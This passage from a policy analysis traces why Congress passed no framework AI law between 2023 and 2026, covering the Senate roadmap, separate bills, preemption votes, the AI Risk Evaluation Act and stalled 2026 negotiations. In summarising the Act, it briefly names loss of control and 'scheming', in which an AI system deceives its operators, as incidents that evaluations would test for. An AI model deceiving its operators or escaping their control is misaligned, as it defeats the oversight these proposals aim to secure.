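Most civil society groups were much less happy, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2024), an advocacy group, called the roadmap an important step forward. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, welcomed its support for a privacy law but regretted that it offered no lasting system of oversight. He had argued for an expert digital regulator at the sixth forum. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had attended the second, thought the Working Group had compromised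 too early, so that the roadmap starts where many attempts at major legislation end, "whittled down by compromise". This is a strong criticism because senators usually make concessions to win votes for a particular bill, and the Working Group made them before there was one.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic". They wanted to require companies to show that their products are safe before release, which is much closer to the licensing framework than to the roadmap. The charge has some basis, since Schumer's June 2023 speech had given committee chairs a reason to wait for the forums. But there is little evidence that delay was the purpose, and the committees kept working. The Senate had scheduled about a dozen AI hearings by mid-September 2023, and its Rules Committee voted on three election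 bills on the day the roadmap came out.

On 20 May the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organisations and advocates released a "shadow report" (EPIC, 2024). The report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024), sets out eleven areas for enforceable legislation, including labour, competition, privacy and policing the industry's claims about its products, and links to 206 sources. Its signatories include Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor who had warned Blumenthal and Hawley about half measures. The coalition noted that 41% of forum participants had ties to technology companies, and argued that a process built around industry had naturally produced a document that industry liked.

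That share is large, but the other participants may still have had influence. The coalition also cites more than $64 million that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent on lobbying in 2023, a total that includes lobbying on issues other than AI. Guests at the fourth forum discussed environmental risks, and the roadmap includes recommendations on data centres' energy use, though it treats this mainly as a matter of cost and competition with China. The coalition therefore overstates its case when it claims that the process entirely left out AI's effects on the environment. Its claim that the roadmap commits Congress to no particular safeguard is better supported.

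Legal and policy analysts were more measured. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) called the roadmap a crucial step but noted that many readers found it short on detail after so much work. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier that she liked the roadmap's focus on capabilities but that it missed a chance to recommend clearer liability rules for models with certain biological capabilities. Gambhir and other analysts at the consultancy ML Strategies still thought comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely in that Congress.

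Schumer answered that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, not to produce legislation itself. He hoped the committees would "come out with bipartisan legislation that we can pass" before the end of 2024. He was right about the procedure, but the group's members could have recommended definite rules or drafted some. They had introduced a bill in October 2023, which mostly called for studies and a programme to reward people who find flaws in AI systems. In the roadmap, they named particular research funding bills for committees to pass. They told Jalonick that they had sometimes disagreed about the best way forward, which probably explains why they were much more definite about spending than about developers' duties.

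## Why no framework law passed, 2023 to 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced their licensing framework as a bill, so no committee had a text to amend or vote on. Blumenthal had hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without one. The two senators turned parts of the plan into separate bills. What happened to those bills, and to a few others on AI, is the best evidence of why Congress passed no framework law.

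### Separate bills, 2023 and 2024

The first was the short bill to remove Section 230 protection from generative AI. On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting. Schumer could still have scheduled a debate and a vote, but he did not. The episode is therefore better evidence that Hawley faced opposition within his own party than that one senator can stop an AI bill.

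Committees made more progress in 2024. The Rules Committee approved three election bills in May, and the Commerce Committee approved a batch of AI bills on 31 July. Most of the Commerce bills concerned research, standards or training. One, from Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, came closer to framework legislation. As introduced, it would have made companies report on high-impact AI systems and certify that the riskiest ones met federal standards. Schumer never brought the bill to a vote, despite its senior Republican sponsor. Disputes between committees cannot explain that, because the bill had already passed the committee stage, where most bills fail.

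The House is a more likely explanation. Republicans controlled it, and Steve Scalise, their majority leader, said publicly in mid-2024 that government should not get in the way of AI innovation. A bipartisan House task force recommended an incremental approach that December. A Senate leader has little reason to spend days of floor time on a bill that the House will ignore. The effect of Scalise's opposition on Schumer's decisions is an inference.

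### Two votes in 2025

In 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, Congress passed one AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic AI fakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

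The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had also called for a ban on sexual deepfakes, so this small part of it is now law. The harm was obvious, an existing agency could enforce the removal rule, and the bill required almost nothing new of AI developers. Trump and the First Lady supported it. An AI bill can evidently get through Senate procedure and a crowded calendar when party leaders want it and few people oppose it.

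The second vote was on preemption. The House had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill, and the Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Special rules let the Senate pass such budget bills by a simple majority, so the ban's supporters did not need any Democrats. But on 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that Congress should not block state laws before passing protections of its own.

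The vote count overstates the agreement, since Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But too few Republicans would support preemption without federal rules to replace the state ones. This policy disagreement would have defeated the ban with or without a Senate filibuster.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

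The programme would test how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. It also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Expert teams would attack each system as a skilled criminal might, and the developer would get a formal report on the results.

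No one could deploy a covered system without taking part and supplying information, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no safety criteria or pass mark, so a developer could release a system even after a terrible report, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as barring deployment until a model meets safety criteria. The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), is more accurate in stating that developers would have to submit information before deployment. The department might still slow a release by asking for more material, but it could not refuse one because the system was dangerous.

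| | Licensing framework, 2023 | AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Condition for release | A licence | Taking part in the programme and supplying information |
| Authority | Independent oversight body | Department of Energy |
| Penalty | Not specified | At least $1 million a day |
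| Private lawsuits | Yes | No provision |
| Duration | No end date | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The bill is clearer than the framework about timing. It defines "deploy" as giving anyone outside the company access to a system, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model internally. But the duty to take part would apply from the first steps toward a training run, so the government would know something about models that never reach the public.

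The bill is also clearer about which models it covers, but its test could become outdated, as Altman had warned of any threshold based on computing power. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. If algorithms became more efficient before Congress acted, powerful models could fall below the threshold.

Licensing remained a possible later step. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommended licensing requirements and other measures, and suggested any new agency that might be needed. The programme would also draw up options for managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation.

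Hawley and Blumenthal's bill left out most of what critics had attacked in 2023, including the new regulator, the licences and the private lawsuits. A year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote, which suggests that those provisions had not been the framework's main obstacle. The Senate had sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, rather than to Judiciary, where the two senators had developed their framework.

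### The push for a vote in September 2026

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products posed existential risks. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes the response in Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders urging a vote on their bill, citing recent hacks of public websites by swarms of AI agents. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were promoting their own comprehensive AI bill.

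A third bill had more powerful backers. Thune, by now majority leader, was negotiating a draft with Cruz and Klobuchar. Stan (2026) describes the draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on Reuters' reporting. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

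The draft went further than the AI Risk Evaluation Act on blocking releases. It was still not a licensing regime, because companies did not need permission to release a model, though the government could step in to block it. But Republican leaders were now discussing the power to block releases, which the roadmap had not recommended two years earlier. The draft also offered federal rules in exchange for preemption, as Blackburn had wanted in 2025.

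The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had already cancelled a committee vote due before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them that without bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that."

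Other senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent. John Kennedy sought it for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He thought this was the only feasible idea in the near term and said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked Kennedy's bill (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). Another Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, although the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

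House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Solender reports that Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. On 29 September, Johnson and Trump met AI executives privately, and the White House announced that the companies had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

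The same day, Hawley announced plans for another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design. He argued for it at a hearing he held on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans on his subcommittee stayed closer to Trump's position and stressed competition with China. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough.

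### Who should write the law

The stalled talks revived the 2023 dispute over who should write AI legislation. On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper took up the idea in his November letter to the candidates for Democratic leader. He also wanted a plan ready for the new leader's first day, covering independent evaluation of models, cyber and biological risks, and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

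According to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, the committee would have "power and resources" and would complement the existing committees, but it is unclear whether it could vote on bills. If it could, the chairs of Commerce and Judiciary would have to give up some control over one of the most important subjects in Congress, and they would probably resist. Otherwise, it would resemble the AI Working Group with a permanent staff, and Commerce and Judiciary would still decide what reached the floor.

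Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who challenged Schumer for the leadership after the Democrats' midterm victory, blamed Senate procedure. He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safeguards, liability for AI companies, and new procedures to keep bills opposed by powerful corporations from stalling indefinitely.

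Schumer won the secret ballot for Democratic leader on 1 December. Van Hollen got 12 votes, according to Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*. The vote was not a referendum on AI. MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reports that the two men agree on most issues and that senators also cared about having a younger messenger and more chances of promotion. But Schumer, who organised the Insight Forums, will control the floor again.

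The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that in early December Democrats were promising action on AI in the new Congress. The select committee was still a proposal. If Congress does not pass the AI Risk Evaluation Act before 3 January 2027, the bill will expire and Hawley and Blumenthal will have to introduce it again.

### Weighing the explanations

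The 60-vote rule's effect on these bills is mostly an inference, because no leader ever forced a vote to end debate on a framework bill. The rule probably discourages leaders from scheduling bills that lack support. Both parties can use the Senate's rules to block bills. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026) reports that Democrats, then in the minority, stopped a Republican-led data center bill because they thought it was too weak.

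Senators' statements show that the calendar played a role, but only for the autumn of 2026, and Congress had three years to act. A deadline matters when negotiators are close to agreement, and Cruz and Klobuchar apparently were not.

Divided committee jurisdiction is a weaker explanation, because committees approved AI bills in 2024 even though several shared responsibility for AI. Hawley alone pursued the issue through a Judiciary subcommittee, a Homeland Security subcommittee and a bill in Commerce. There is better evidence for the power of a single chair, since Cruz cancelled the committee vote in 2026.

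Disagreement over policy is well documented. In 2025 the Senate rejected preempting state AI laws without federal rules, and the dispute over who should test models was unresolved when talks stalled in 2026. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Opposition to a new agency seems to have mattered less over time, since bills without one also stalled.

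Industry influence is the hardest factor to assess. The companies had access to lawmakers. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in the preceding weeks. But it also said it wanted federal safety legislation, and nothing in this record ties the failure of a particular bill to lobbying. The companies may have had more effect through their voluntary commitments, which leaders who did not want a law could cite as an alternative.

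Opposition from party leaders is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. Scalise publicly resisted new regulation in 2024, as did Johnson and Trump in 2026, and the one AI law that passed had Trump's support. A bill might still have failed without their opposition, and the moratorium vote shows that Republican leaders could not always get what they wanted. Democrats will control the House from January, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the floor. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats will need four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes the bill, they will need eleven to override him, along with two-thirds of the House.
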